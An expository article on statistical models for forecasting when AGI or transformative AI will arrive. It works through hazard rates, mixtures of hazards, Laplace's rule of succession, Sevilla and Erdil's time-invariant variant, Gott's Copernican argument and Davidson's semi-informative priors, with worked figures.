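# Yearly-chance models of when transformative AI arrives: constant hazard, independence, and what happens when they fail

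## Turning a yearly chance into a forecast of when

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. To forecast when either will arrive, some forecasters extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do, and some poll experts. Others treat each year as a trial with some chance that the AI arrives, followed by another trial the next year if it doesn't. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast AGI this way for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or a breakdown. In this case, "survival" means only that AGI has not arrived yet.

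Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI this year at 2%. The chance over a longer period also depends on what they assume about later years and how sure they are of the 2%. If the chance is 2% in every year, the total is 18% over 10 years, 64% over 50 and 87% over 100. Other forecasters can agree about this year and correctly calculate 49% for the century, or almost 100%.

### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

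The hazard rate, or hazard, is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability is the chance that it has still not happened by a given time. To get from one to the other, take each year's chance of no event and multiply. With hazards h₁, h₂ and so on,

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ),

and the chance of AGI within n years is 1 − S(n). For a steady 2%, fifty factors of 0.98 multiply to 0.36, hence the 64%. Adding the yearly chances would give 100%, which is too high because the 2% for year 40 applies only to futures in which the first 39 years went by without AGI.

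Time can also run continuously. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, a review of the formulas that demographers use, give the standard relation

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t), the cumulative hazard, is the hazard summed over every instant from now to time t. Cumulative hazards add where yearly survival factors multiply. A 2% yearly chance corresponds to a continuous rate of −ln(0.98), or 0.0202 a year, so that fifty years accumulate 1.01 and exp(−1.01) again gives 0.36. As that example shows, a cumulative hazard can exceed 1, since it is not a probability. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, an essay on predicting how long a web service will last, presents the constant continuous rate as the natural extension of the yearly trial. A rate converts cleanly from years to months, so the choice of unit makes no difference to the answer.

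The hazard is a conditional chance: the chance that AGI arrives in a particular year, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. It is easy to confuse with the unconditional chance that AGI arrives in that year, judged from today. With a known 2% hazard, the conditional chance for year 50 is 2%, but the unconditional chance is 0.98⁴⁹ × 0.02, or about 0.7%, because AGI must first fail to arrive for 49 years. The unconditional chances form a geometric distribution, which declines every year even though the hazard stays constant. A declining plot of these chances therefore doesn't imply that the forecaster expects research to slow down.

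If the hazard is known and constant, the median remaining wait is the same from any starting time, as with radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points this out and adds that only constant-hazard curves have this property. At 2% a year, the median wait is about 34 years, and after fifty years without AGI it is still about 34 years.

A constant hazard, however small, also makes the event certain in the long run, but a falling hazard may not. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives an example in which each year's cumulative hazard is 60% of the previous year's. The chance of surviving forever then equals the chance of surviving two and a half years at the initial rate. If that rate is 2%, the chance that the event ever happens is about 5%.

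### When years are independent, and for whom

If the yearly hazard is 2% and the forecaster knows it, a decade without transformative AI leaves the chance for the following year at 2%, just as earlier tosses of a coin with a known bias don't change the chance of heads on the next toss.

If the coin's bias is unknown, the tosses are still physically independent, but a run of tails suggests that the coin favours tails, so a sensible observer lowers the chance of heads. Similarly, years can be independent given the true hazard but dependent for a forecaster who has to guess it, because each failure is evidence about the hazard. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer of Davidson's forecast, makes the same distinction between p, the fixed chance of success in each trial, and a person's probability of AGI next year, which reflects their beliefs about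 p. Laplace's rule of succession addresses how fast that probability should fall with each failed year.

External conditions can also make the chances in different years depend on one another. Funding for AI research comes in booms and slumps, and a slump this year makes a slump next year more likely. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 3.5% in a boom and 0.5% in a slump, with both equally common. If conditions change at random each year, the average is 2% and the fifty-year total is 64%, the same as with a constant hazard. If every boom or slump lasts a decade, the total is 62%. If the starting condition lasts all fifty years, it is 53%. Cycles of ordinary length therefore change a long forecast little, at least with these numbers. They matter more over a few years, and a forecaster who can see that a boom is under way should start from 3.5%.

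Whether several technical requirements for AGI are independent of each other is a separate question, which arises only for forecasts that multiply the probabilities of those requirements.

### Three forecasts that agree about this year

In the table below, all three forecasters give AGI a 2% chance of arriving this year. One knows that the chance is 2% every year. Another thinks the yearly chance is permanently either 0% or 4%, with equal probability. A forecast like this, averaged over several possible hazards, is called a mixture. The third expects the hazard to grow by 5% each year, to 2.1% in year 2, about 2.2% in year 3, and so on.

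| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Year in which the total passes 50% | Chance for year 51, if AGI has not arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 35 | 2% |
| Even mixture of 0% and 4% | 17% | 44% | 49% | never | 0.5% |
| 2%, rising 5% a year | 22% | 99% | 100% | 21 | 23% |

The forecasts differ greatly over a century but are nearly the same over ten years, so waiting a decade would do little to show which forecaster was right.

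The hazard cannot grow by 5% a year indefinitely, because it would reach 100% in year 82. But the long-run result does not depend on such growth continuing. If the hazard stops growing after twenty years and stays at 5.3%, the total chance over fifty years is still 90%.

The mixture is also extreme, since it puts half its weight on AGI never arriving, which caps the total probability at 50%. An even mixture of 1% and 3% yearly chances gives a 59% chance of AGI within fifty years and 79% within a hundred. These figures are closer to those for a known 2% yearly chance, but still below them.

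### Why uncertainty about a constant hazard lowers the total

This gap has nothing to do with the particular numbers. Let p be the unknown yearly chance, the same every year, and let p̄ be its average over everything the forecaster thinks possible. For any given p, survival over n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. From two years onwards this function of p is convex: it drops steeply at first and then flattens, so that a straight line joining two points on the curve lies above it. (Its second derivative, n(n − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻², is never negative.) Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Hence

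average of (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ (1 − p̄)ⁿ,

with equality only for n = 1 or for a forecaster who is certain of p. The left-hand side is the forecaster's own survival probability, because the survival curve of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' curves, as Vaupel and Missov set out. More survival means a lower total chance of the event, which completes the proof.

Over two years, the two survival probabilities differ by exactly the variance of p. In the example, the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004, so survival is 96.08% for the mixture and 96.04% for the known 2%. That difference is negligible, but it grows to 20 percentage points at fifty years and almost 38 at a hundred.

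The result holds when the average yearly chance is fixed, but in practice new doubts often shift that average. If a forecaster replaces a firm 2% with an even split between 1% and 10%, the average rises to 5.5%. The chance of arrival within fifty years rises from 64% to just under 70%, yet the chance within a hundred years falls from 87% to 82%. By then the 10% possibility has contributed nearly all it can, so any further increase comes almost entirely from the 1% possibility.

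### Why the mixture's hazard falls when no component's does

In the table, the mixture's hazard drops from 2% to 0.5% over fifty years, even though both of its component hazards are constant. Demographers know this effect well. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are more robust on average, and the group's death rate climbs more slowly than any individual's. If individual rates are constant, the group's rate falls for the same reason.

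*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1983) gives an example in which 60% of a population faces a constant hazard of 6% a year and the rest a constant 1%. The combined hazard starts at 4%, falls to 2.8% after twenty years and reaches about 1.2% after seventy-five. The paper applies the idea to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Individuals may reform over time, or some may always have been likely to reoffend and others never, with the likely reoffenders dropping out of the count early.

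AGI can arrive in only one world, so a forecaster has no population of people to watch. Instead, the possible hazards take the place of the people, and each year without AGI shifts weight from the higher hazards to the lower ones. In the even mixture of 0% and 4%, the weight on 4% falls from 50% to 40% after ten years without AGI, and to 11% after fifty. The forecaster's hazard is that weight times 4%. Vaupel and Missov's formula for the make-up of the surviving population is, in this setting, Bayes' rule for updating on evidence.

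Their review also gives the speed of the fall:

change in the mixture's hazard = average change in the component hazards − variance of the component hazards.

If every component hazard is constant, the first term is zero, and the overall hazard must fall as long as any doubt about the true hazard remains. In the example, the variance starts at 0.0004, so the hazard falls by about 0.04 percentage points in the second year, from 2% to 1.96%. A forecaster's yearly chance can decline this way even if they don't believe AGI is getting harder to build.

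Uncertainty about the hazard is rarely limited to two possible values. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2% (many small values, a few large ones), the chance of survival to year t becomes 1/(1 + 0.02t). This curve is a hyperbola, with a much longer tail than exponential decay, and the chance that the event has happened is 50% by fifty years and 67% by a hundred. The same curve appears in research on impatience. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, started from the observation that a known constant risk of losing a future reward justifies discounting it exponentially, but experimental subjects don't discount this way. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains his result, a person who weights each possible constant hazard by its probability gets a roughly hyperbolic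 curve instead.

### Hazards that really rise or fall

The hazard itself may also change. More money and computing power could raise it, and it could fall if researchers use up the easy ideas. Davidson concedes that a constant chance of success in each trial is unrealistic. The simplest model that drops the assumption is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here s sets the time scale (at t = s, survival is down to 37%) and k is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises with time when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Doubling the time multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2ᵏ, so the shape matters more in longer forecasts. If the ten-year chance is fixed at 18%, then with k = 0.5 the chance is 36% at fifty years and 47% at a hundred. With k = 1 it is 64% and 87%, and with k = 2 it is already above 99% at fifty years.

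Unlike the constant hazard, the Weibull hazard requires someone to choose a start date, t = 0. The hazard at that date is zero if k is above 1 and infinite if k is below 1, so "2% this year" makes sense only at some later point on the curve. The Weibull hazard also cannot rise and then fall. Demographers often prefer the Gompertz hazard, which grows by a fixed percentage per unit of time, as the hazard in the table's last row does.

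Even when a hazard grows exponentially, uncertainty about its level keeps the forecaster's overall hazard from rising indefinitely. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, show that if individual hazards grow exponentially at rate b, and their relative levels follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family that includes the exponential) with mean 1 and variance σ², the combined hazard levels off at b/σ². For the hazard that starts at 2% and rises 5% a year, uncertainty of σ² = 1 about its level keeps the forecaster's yearly hazard below about 4.9% and lowers the fifty-year total from the table's 99% to 81%.

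Allowing some chance that the event is impossible has a stronger effect. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* includes a case in which 95% of a population faces a steadily rising hazard of 0.2% times age, and the other 5% is immune. The combined hazard peaks at about 6.5% near age 44, then declines as the immune make up a growing share of the survivors. Similarly, if a forecaster expects ever faster progress but reserves 5% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built, their yearly chance would rise and then fall.

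Inferring the underlying hazards from a fitted curve is harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a study of how often AI systems fail during long tasks, restates a classical theorem that any Weibull curve with a shape (k) of 1 or less could be a mixture of constant hazards. A good fit with k = 0.6 is therefore equally compatible with a hazard that declines over time and with a mixture of hazards that each stay constant. To tell them apart, Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task, but the arrival of AGI can be observed only once.

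## Laplace's rule and the unknown yearly chance

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. A forecaster who knows only that nobody has built AGI yet faces a similar problem. Laplace's rule of succession keeps the estimated chance of AGI above zero, whereas dividing successes by attempts would put it at zero after a single failed year.

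### Deriving the rule

Assume that every trial has the same probability of success, p, and that the forecaster has no idea what p is. Laplace expressed this ignorance as a uniform prior: before any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should therefore weight each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ after seeing n failures. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under those weights,

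∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Laplace's rule gives the same estimate as simple counting would if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. These imaginary trials are called virtual observations. The virtual success keeps the estimate above zero, no matter how many failures follow.

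Each further failure raises n by one, so the chance of no success in the next m trials is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

### AGI after 64 failed years

Davidson starts counting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. With one trial per calendar year, he has 64 failures by 2020, which gives AGI a chance of 1/66, or 1.5%, in the following year. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the chance is 16/81, or about 20%. (Davidson's printed product for those years runs one factor too far, to 81/82 instead of 80/81, but his rounded answer is right.)

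A forecaster who was certain of a fixed yearly chance of 1/66 would say 22% for the same 16 years. The difference grows over a century, with 61% under Laplace's rule and 78% under the fixed chance. This difference comes from uncertainty about p, as it did with the mixtures above. After another hundred years without AGI, the next year's chance under Laplace's rule would be 1/166, or 0.6%.

### Too much optimism at the start

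With no failures to count, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone who applied it at the time of the Dartmouth workshop would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance that puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, only lowers the ten-year figure to 82%.

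Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, as people knew well before 1956. He adds that the rule's initial optimism also inflates the forecast for 2036, since a lower starting chance would bring the 20% down. A higher one would hardly raise it, because, as Davidson notes in his report for Open Philanthropy, the failures so far limit the forecast to 20% even for someone who began almost certain of immediate success. Laplace's rule thus gives nearly the highest forecast possible with one virtual success and this number of failures, which is why Davidson uses less extreme priors for his own forecast.

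### An answer that depends on the unit

A year is an arbitrary trial length. If each trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials and the chance of AGI in that decade is 5/6. With monthly trials, that chance is 120/121.

| Length of one trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance by 2036, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
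| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

The last column hardly varies, because by 2020 the real failures far outnumber the virtual observations. The choice of unit therefore has little effect on a forecast made now. The rule still has a fault, since nobody's expectations in 1956 should have depended on whether they counted in months or years.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, trace the problem to the prior. They imagine two seismologists who have records of a single decade, with no earthquakes in it. The first treats the decade as one failed trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The second treats it as ten failed yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Their answers differ because, before looking at any records, the first gave an earthquake in a given decade a chance of 1/2, and the second gave it 10/11.

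### Removing the unit

Sevilla and Erdil replace the separate trials with a Poisson process, in which events can occur at any moment at a constant average rate λ. This is the continuous version of a constant hazard, so the chance of no event in a period of length t is exp(−λt).

They then look for a prior on λ that doesn't depend on the unit of time. Let f be the density of the prior, and let λ = cλ′, where λ′ is the same rate in a different unit. (If λ is per year and λ′ per month, c is 12.) Choosing the prior first and then converting to the new unit gives the density c f(cλ′), while converting first gives f(λ′). These agree for every c only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ. Under this prior, a rate between 0.1% and 1% a year is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. The prior's total weight is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution, but with enough data Bayes' rule can still turn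 it into one.

After S events in a period T, the weight on each rate is proportional to λ^(S−1) exp(−λT). Averaging exp(−λt) over these weights gives the chance of no event during a further period t:

(1 + t/T)^(−S).

Only the ratio t/T matters, so years and months give the same answer.

For AGI, however, S is zero, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the event never happens. The trouble comes from rates close to zero, which the 1/λ prior favours so heavily that no run of failures can outweigh them. Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to add one virtual success. The weights become proportional to exp(−λT), the chance of no event becomes T/(T + t), and the chance of at least one is

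t/(T + t).

With T = 64 and t = 16, that is exactly 20%.

Independence from the unit of time doesn't justify choosing one virtual success over a half or two. With v virtual successes, the chance of the event is 1 − (T/(T + t))^v, which depends only on the ratio of t to T for any v. For AGI by 2036, half a virtual success gives 11% and two give 36%.

Sevilla and Erdil offer two reasons for choosing one. If the forecaster applies Laplace's original rule to ever shorter trials, the result approaches t/(T + t), as the table's last column suggests. They also reach this formula from a much simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that favours simple computer programs. Their version considers only programs that print some number k of zeros and then ones forever, and gives each a weight of about 1/k². This assumes that a one will eventually appear, and they note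 that every rule of succession makes the same assumption. If they allowed a program that prints zeros forever, its weight would grow with every failure. For AGI, t/(T + t) approaches 100% at distant dates only because the forecaster has assumed in advance that AGI will eventually arrive.

Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Their example of large earthquakes in Chile shows how much the choice of prior matters when data are scarce, and for AGI there are no events to count. With two earthquakes in the data, their method gives a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With thirteen, their method gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%.

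The new formula is still too optimistic at first. One year after the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using it to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back.

### The longer the wait so far, the longer the wait to come

Setting t/(T + t) to one half gives t = T, so the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. It was 64 years in 2020, and it will be 128 years if AGI has not arrived after 128 years. The median grows because the forecaster's average hazard falls to 1/T after T years, whereas under a known constant hazard it would stay the same. The mean remaining wait is infinite because the chance of very long waits shrinks so slowly.

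The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) from the idea that an observer probably doesn't occupy a special place or time. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, when its future is longer than its past. More generally, the chance that the future lasts at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). Setting Y = t/T gives T/(T + t), which is Sevilla and Erdil's chance of no event.

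Gott usually gives a 95% interval for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. After 64 years of AI research without AGI, this puts the remaining wait between about 20 months and 2,500 years.

### An earlier use for AI

Almost a decade before Sevilla and Erdil's paper, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed forecasting AI with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the total wait exceeds x, given that it has already lasted T, is (T/x)^α. Their preferred version sets α = 1, which is the continuous limit of Laplace's rule and gives a chance of t/(T + t) that the wait ends within the next t years. Their arguments for it included Laplace's rule and dimensional analysis, which implies that a forecast can depend only on the ratio of future to past time if the time already elapsed is the only time scale available.

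According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New Paper* (2013), they used the distribution to predict when researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, not when AGI itself will arrive. The announcement compares this to predicting when a plane will start to taxi, not when it will take off. This makes the model easier to defend, because in 1970 anyone could see that AGI was not a year away, but it was much harder to rule out an insight that would make the remaining path clear.

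Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should emphasize short-term strategies more than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, if the count starts in 1956, the median remaining wait in 2013 was 57 years, and the chance that the wait would end within ten years was 10/67, or 15%. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives less than 1%. Davidson also credits them with arguing against the normal distribution because its tail falls so fast that, after centuries of failure, a forecaster would grow more and more confident of success in the next year.

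### Is the number of failures all that anyone knows?

The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning cannot justify his predictions. Half of a mixed collection of things, observed at random moments, are in the first half of their lives. But once you know how old a particular thing is, the relevant comparison is with things that have reached the same age. How much longer they will last depends on how long such things tend to last, and the Copernican argument contains no information about that. Gott's formula then holds only for a special prior, in which the chance of lasting longer than T is proportional to 1/T. Caves would use the formula only for phenomena with no identifiable time scales.

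For the same reason, the formula's apparent success across a group does not prove that it works for each member. *Space Longevity* reports that Gott's 95% interval was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, with one case still undecided. Caves's analysis predicts a high success rate for a mixed group of leaders on an arbitrary date, but that does not imply that a president who has served for forty years has an even chance of serving forty more.

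Caves gives an example in which a little background knowledge changes the forecast. In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. The rule implied a 10% chance of a title by 2005. Assuming instead that the team had a 1 in 30 chance each year, like any other team, gives 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One title is too little evidence to choose between the two forecasts, but the number of teams in the league is plainly relevant, and Gott's rule doesn't use it.

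AI forecasters have background knowledge too, and they have to use some of it to choose a start date. Laplace's rule leaves out failures before that date, so forecasters must judge when AGI first became a realistic possibility. In Davidson's calculations with the rule, counting from the industrial revolution in 1800 gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000, roughly when enough computing power to match a human brain became affordable, gives 43%.

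Laplace's rule counts only the years without AGI, but forecasters can also see what AI systems are able to do. In 1960, after four failed years, the rule gave AGI a 1/6 chance of arriving the following year, although no machine of the time came close. More recent evidence suggests that the rule's chance is too low. Language models have gone from research projects to everyday tools since 2020. If 2026 ends without AGI, the count of failed years will reach 70, and the rule's chance for the next year will have fallen from 1.5% to 1.4% over the same period. The rule would give the same 1.4% if AI had made no progress at all.

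## Davidson's forecast of AGI from failed years of research

Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, partly because it assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. To correct this, Davidson adds a judgement about how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a starting forecast that draws on general knowledge about research projects but ignores what AI systems can do.

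Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one update a year on how much labour and computing power went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. He asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. AGI here must also cost no more than a human doing the same work, and a collection of narrower programs counts.

### Four inputs and one formula

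The model has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance, judged before any attempt, that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes determines how fast failures lower the estimated chance, which falls faster when there are fewer virtual successes. The start date is the year from which failures count as evidence. The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, which for now is a calendar year of research.

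Applying Laplace's rule means setting these inputs to a first-trial probability of 1/2, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and yearly trials. In his central calendar-year case, Davidson lowers the first-trial probability to 1/300 and keeps the other inputs the same.

A beta distribution represents the forecaster's uncertainty about p, the unknown yearly chance of success. Its density is proportional to

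p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1),

where α is the number of virtual successes and β the number of virtual failures. The mean, α/(α + β), is the first-trial probability. With α = β = 1 the density is flat, which is Laplace's uniform prior. With α = 1 and β = 299 it is highest at zero and falls steeply, so nearly all the weight is on small values of p.

Each failed year multiplies the density by 1 − p. After n failures the result is another beta distribution, with β + n in place of β, and its mean is the chance for the next year:

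E(p) = α/(α + β + n) = 1/(γ + n/α).

Here γ is the inverse of the first-trial probability, so it is 300 in the central case. The second form of the equation separates how hard AGI looked at the start (γ) from the doubt that failures have added since (n/α).

Because the two terms add, one can substitute for the other. Suppose two forecasters each assume one virtual success. One starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures, while the other starts at 1/20 and sees none. Both now give a probability of 1/20, and they will respond identically to every later failure. Moving the start date back therefore has the same effect as choosing a lower first-trial probability.

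### The central case

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the following year was 1/(300 + 64), or 0.27%. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

which leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036.

The 64 failures have little effect on this answer. Without them, the chance for a 16-year period would be 16/315, or 5.1%. Someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. This weakens the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. In Davidson's model, a forecast much below 5% has to come mainly from a low first-trial probability, which means the forecaster already expected a very long wait in 1956.

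The lower starting point also avoids absurdly high early forecasts. The model gives a 10/309, or 3.2%, chance of AGI in the first decade after 1956, whereas Laplace's rule gives 91%.

The unit of time also stops mattering if the forecaster first chooses a probability of AGI over some long period and then derives the first-trial probability from it. With yearly trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of research. The first-trial probability must be 1/3589 to give the same 25% with monthly trials, and the forecast for AGI by 2036 is again 4.2%.

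### Where 1/300 comes from

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compares AGI with four reference classes, or groups of cases that resemble it in some respect.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
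| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he lists 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He then asks how likely a serious field is to reach one of its central aims. A chance of at least 3% in a century corresponds to 1/3000, 25% in a century to 1/300, and 50% in fifty years to 1/50. Because the list contains only successes, it makes research look more reliable than it is, and he tries to allow for this in the conservative estimate.

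The second class is a check on the method. The same reasoning would apply to any other major technology that scientists are trying to build. If it gave all of them a high yearly chance, it would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The third class starts from the frequency of transformative technologies in history, and Davidson assumes there have been two. The yearly chance of AGI should be lower than the chance that at least one transformative technology arrives that year.

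The estimate for mathematical conjectures comes from the research group AI Impacts, which looked at how long well-known conjectures stayed open. This class has the best data, but proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI.

From all this he settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a preference for the higher end, and a single best guess of "~1/300, perhaps higher". He describes the arguments as fairly weak and thinks that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Much depends on the choice: the forecast for 2036 is 1.5% at one end of the range and 8.9% at the other. (Epoch AI's explainer gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, apparently by confusing it with the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make that forecast 15%.)

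Hindsight can also bias the choice of first-trial probability, because anyone choosing one today knows that decades of research have passed without AGI. If that knowledge makes 1/300 seem more sensible than 1/50, the failures lower the forecast twice, once through the choice of prior and again through the update.

### Virtual successes and the start date

The other inputs matter less. To choose the number of virtual successes, Davidson imagines starting with a yearly chance of 1/100 and seeing fifty failures. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate drops to 1/600, which he finds far too drastic because fifty failures are no great surprise at 1/100. With ten, it drops only to 1/105, and to 1/110 after a hundred failures. He finds that too small a change, since a hundred straight failures would happen only about 37% of the time if the true chance were 1/100. One virtual success gives 1/150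 after fifty failures and 1/200 after a hundred, which seems about right to him. He accepts anything from a half to one. In the central case, using a half instead of one lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

With a start date of 2000, the forecast rises to 4.8%. Someone could also choose 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the forecast falls to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought much less technical progress than a year in the twentieth century. Davidson therefore tries weighting each year by the growth of French income per person, a rough measure of progress for which long records exist. The roughly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 trials, and the forecast is 3.1%.

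### A tail of centuries

The model also gives the unconditional chance, as judged in 1956, that AGI arrives in exactly the nth year. With one virtual success it is

P(n) = β/(β + n − 1) × 1/(β + n).

Statisticians call this family of distributions beta-geometric. If the number of virtual successes grows without limit, failures stop affecting the estimate and the distribution becomes geometric, as it is for a known constant hazard. With a finite number of virtual successes, P(n) eventually falls in proportion to 1/n^(1+α), a power law like the one in Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast.

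The tail of such a distribution is very long. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson gives these chances that AGI takes longer than a given number of years:

| Years of effort | Chance of no AGI yet, one virtual success | Chance of no AGI yet, half a virtual success |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 71% |
| 300 | 50% | 58% |
| 600 | 33% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 12% |

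A known yearly chance of 1/300, with no doubt about p, would leave 37% after 300 years and less than 2% after 1,200.

Davidson has no strong intuitions about the distant future and finds these figures broadly acceptable. They will look strange to anyone confident that AGI will arrive by a particular date, and the model can't express that confidence sensibly. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 was 90% sure of AGI within a hundred years. With one virtual success, β must then be about 11, which implies an even chance of AGI by 1967. Because the distribution has a long tail, leaving only 10% of the probability beyond the first hundred years puts most of the other 90% near the start. Davidson recommends a different distribution for people with such an end date in mind.

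### Averaging rival rules

Each choice of the four inputs produces a different rule for updating the forecast. A forecaster who can't decide between several rules can give each a weight and take the average. Davidson at first thought the weights could, and perhaps should, stay fixed. He changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions, which he shows with an example about a red button.

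Alex gives 50% weight to the theory that each press of a button has a 50% chance of making a popping sound, and 50% to the theory that the button never makes a sound. He never changes these weights, so he always gives the next press a 25% chance of making a sound. This implies a chance of 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of hearing at least one sound in the first three presses. But Alex also thinks it 50% likely that the button can't make a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be more than 50%, however often he presses. Someone who noticed the contradiction could offer him a set of bets that he would accept and be certain to lose money on.

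Bayes' rule removes the contradiction. After one silent press, the weight on the first theory should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and after two to 1/5. The chances of a sound on the three presses are then 25%, 17% and 10%, which give a 44% chance of at least one sound. This equals half of 7/8, the chance of at least one sound if the first theory is true.

Forecasts of AGI work the same way. Suppose that someone in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000:

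| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 under this rule | Chance of 64 failures under this rule | Weight in 1956 | Weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 18% | 12% | 33% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 61% | 33% | 36% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 94% | 33% | 56% |

With fixed weights, the forecast for 2036 is 9.5%. With updated weights it is 5.4%, because the 64 failures were very unlikely under the most optimistic rule, which has therefore lost most of its weight. Updating makes less difference when the rules are closer together. For an even mix of 1/100 and 1/1000, the two ends of Davidson's range, updating lowers the forecast only from 5.2% to 4.4%.

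### If AGI may be impossible

Davidson adds a rule under which the yearly chance of AGI is always zero, to allow for the possibility that AGI can't be built. Each year without AGI increases the weight on this rule.

If the impossibility rule starts with a weight of 20% and the central calendar-year rule gets the rest, the weight on impossibility rises to 23% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2%, compared with 4.2% without the impossibility rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight rises to 29% and the forecast falls from 8.9% to 6.3%. With 1/10, the weight rises to 67% and the forecast falls from 18% to 5.9%. So a forecaster who was more optimistic in 1956 can end up with a lower forecast today. With Laplace's 1/2, the weight would reach 94%, leaving a 1.1% chance of AGI by 2036.

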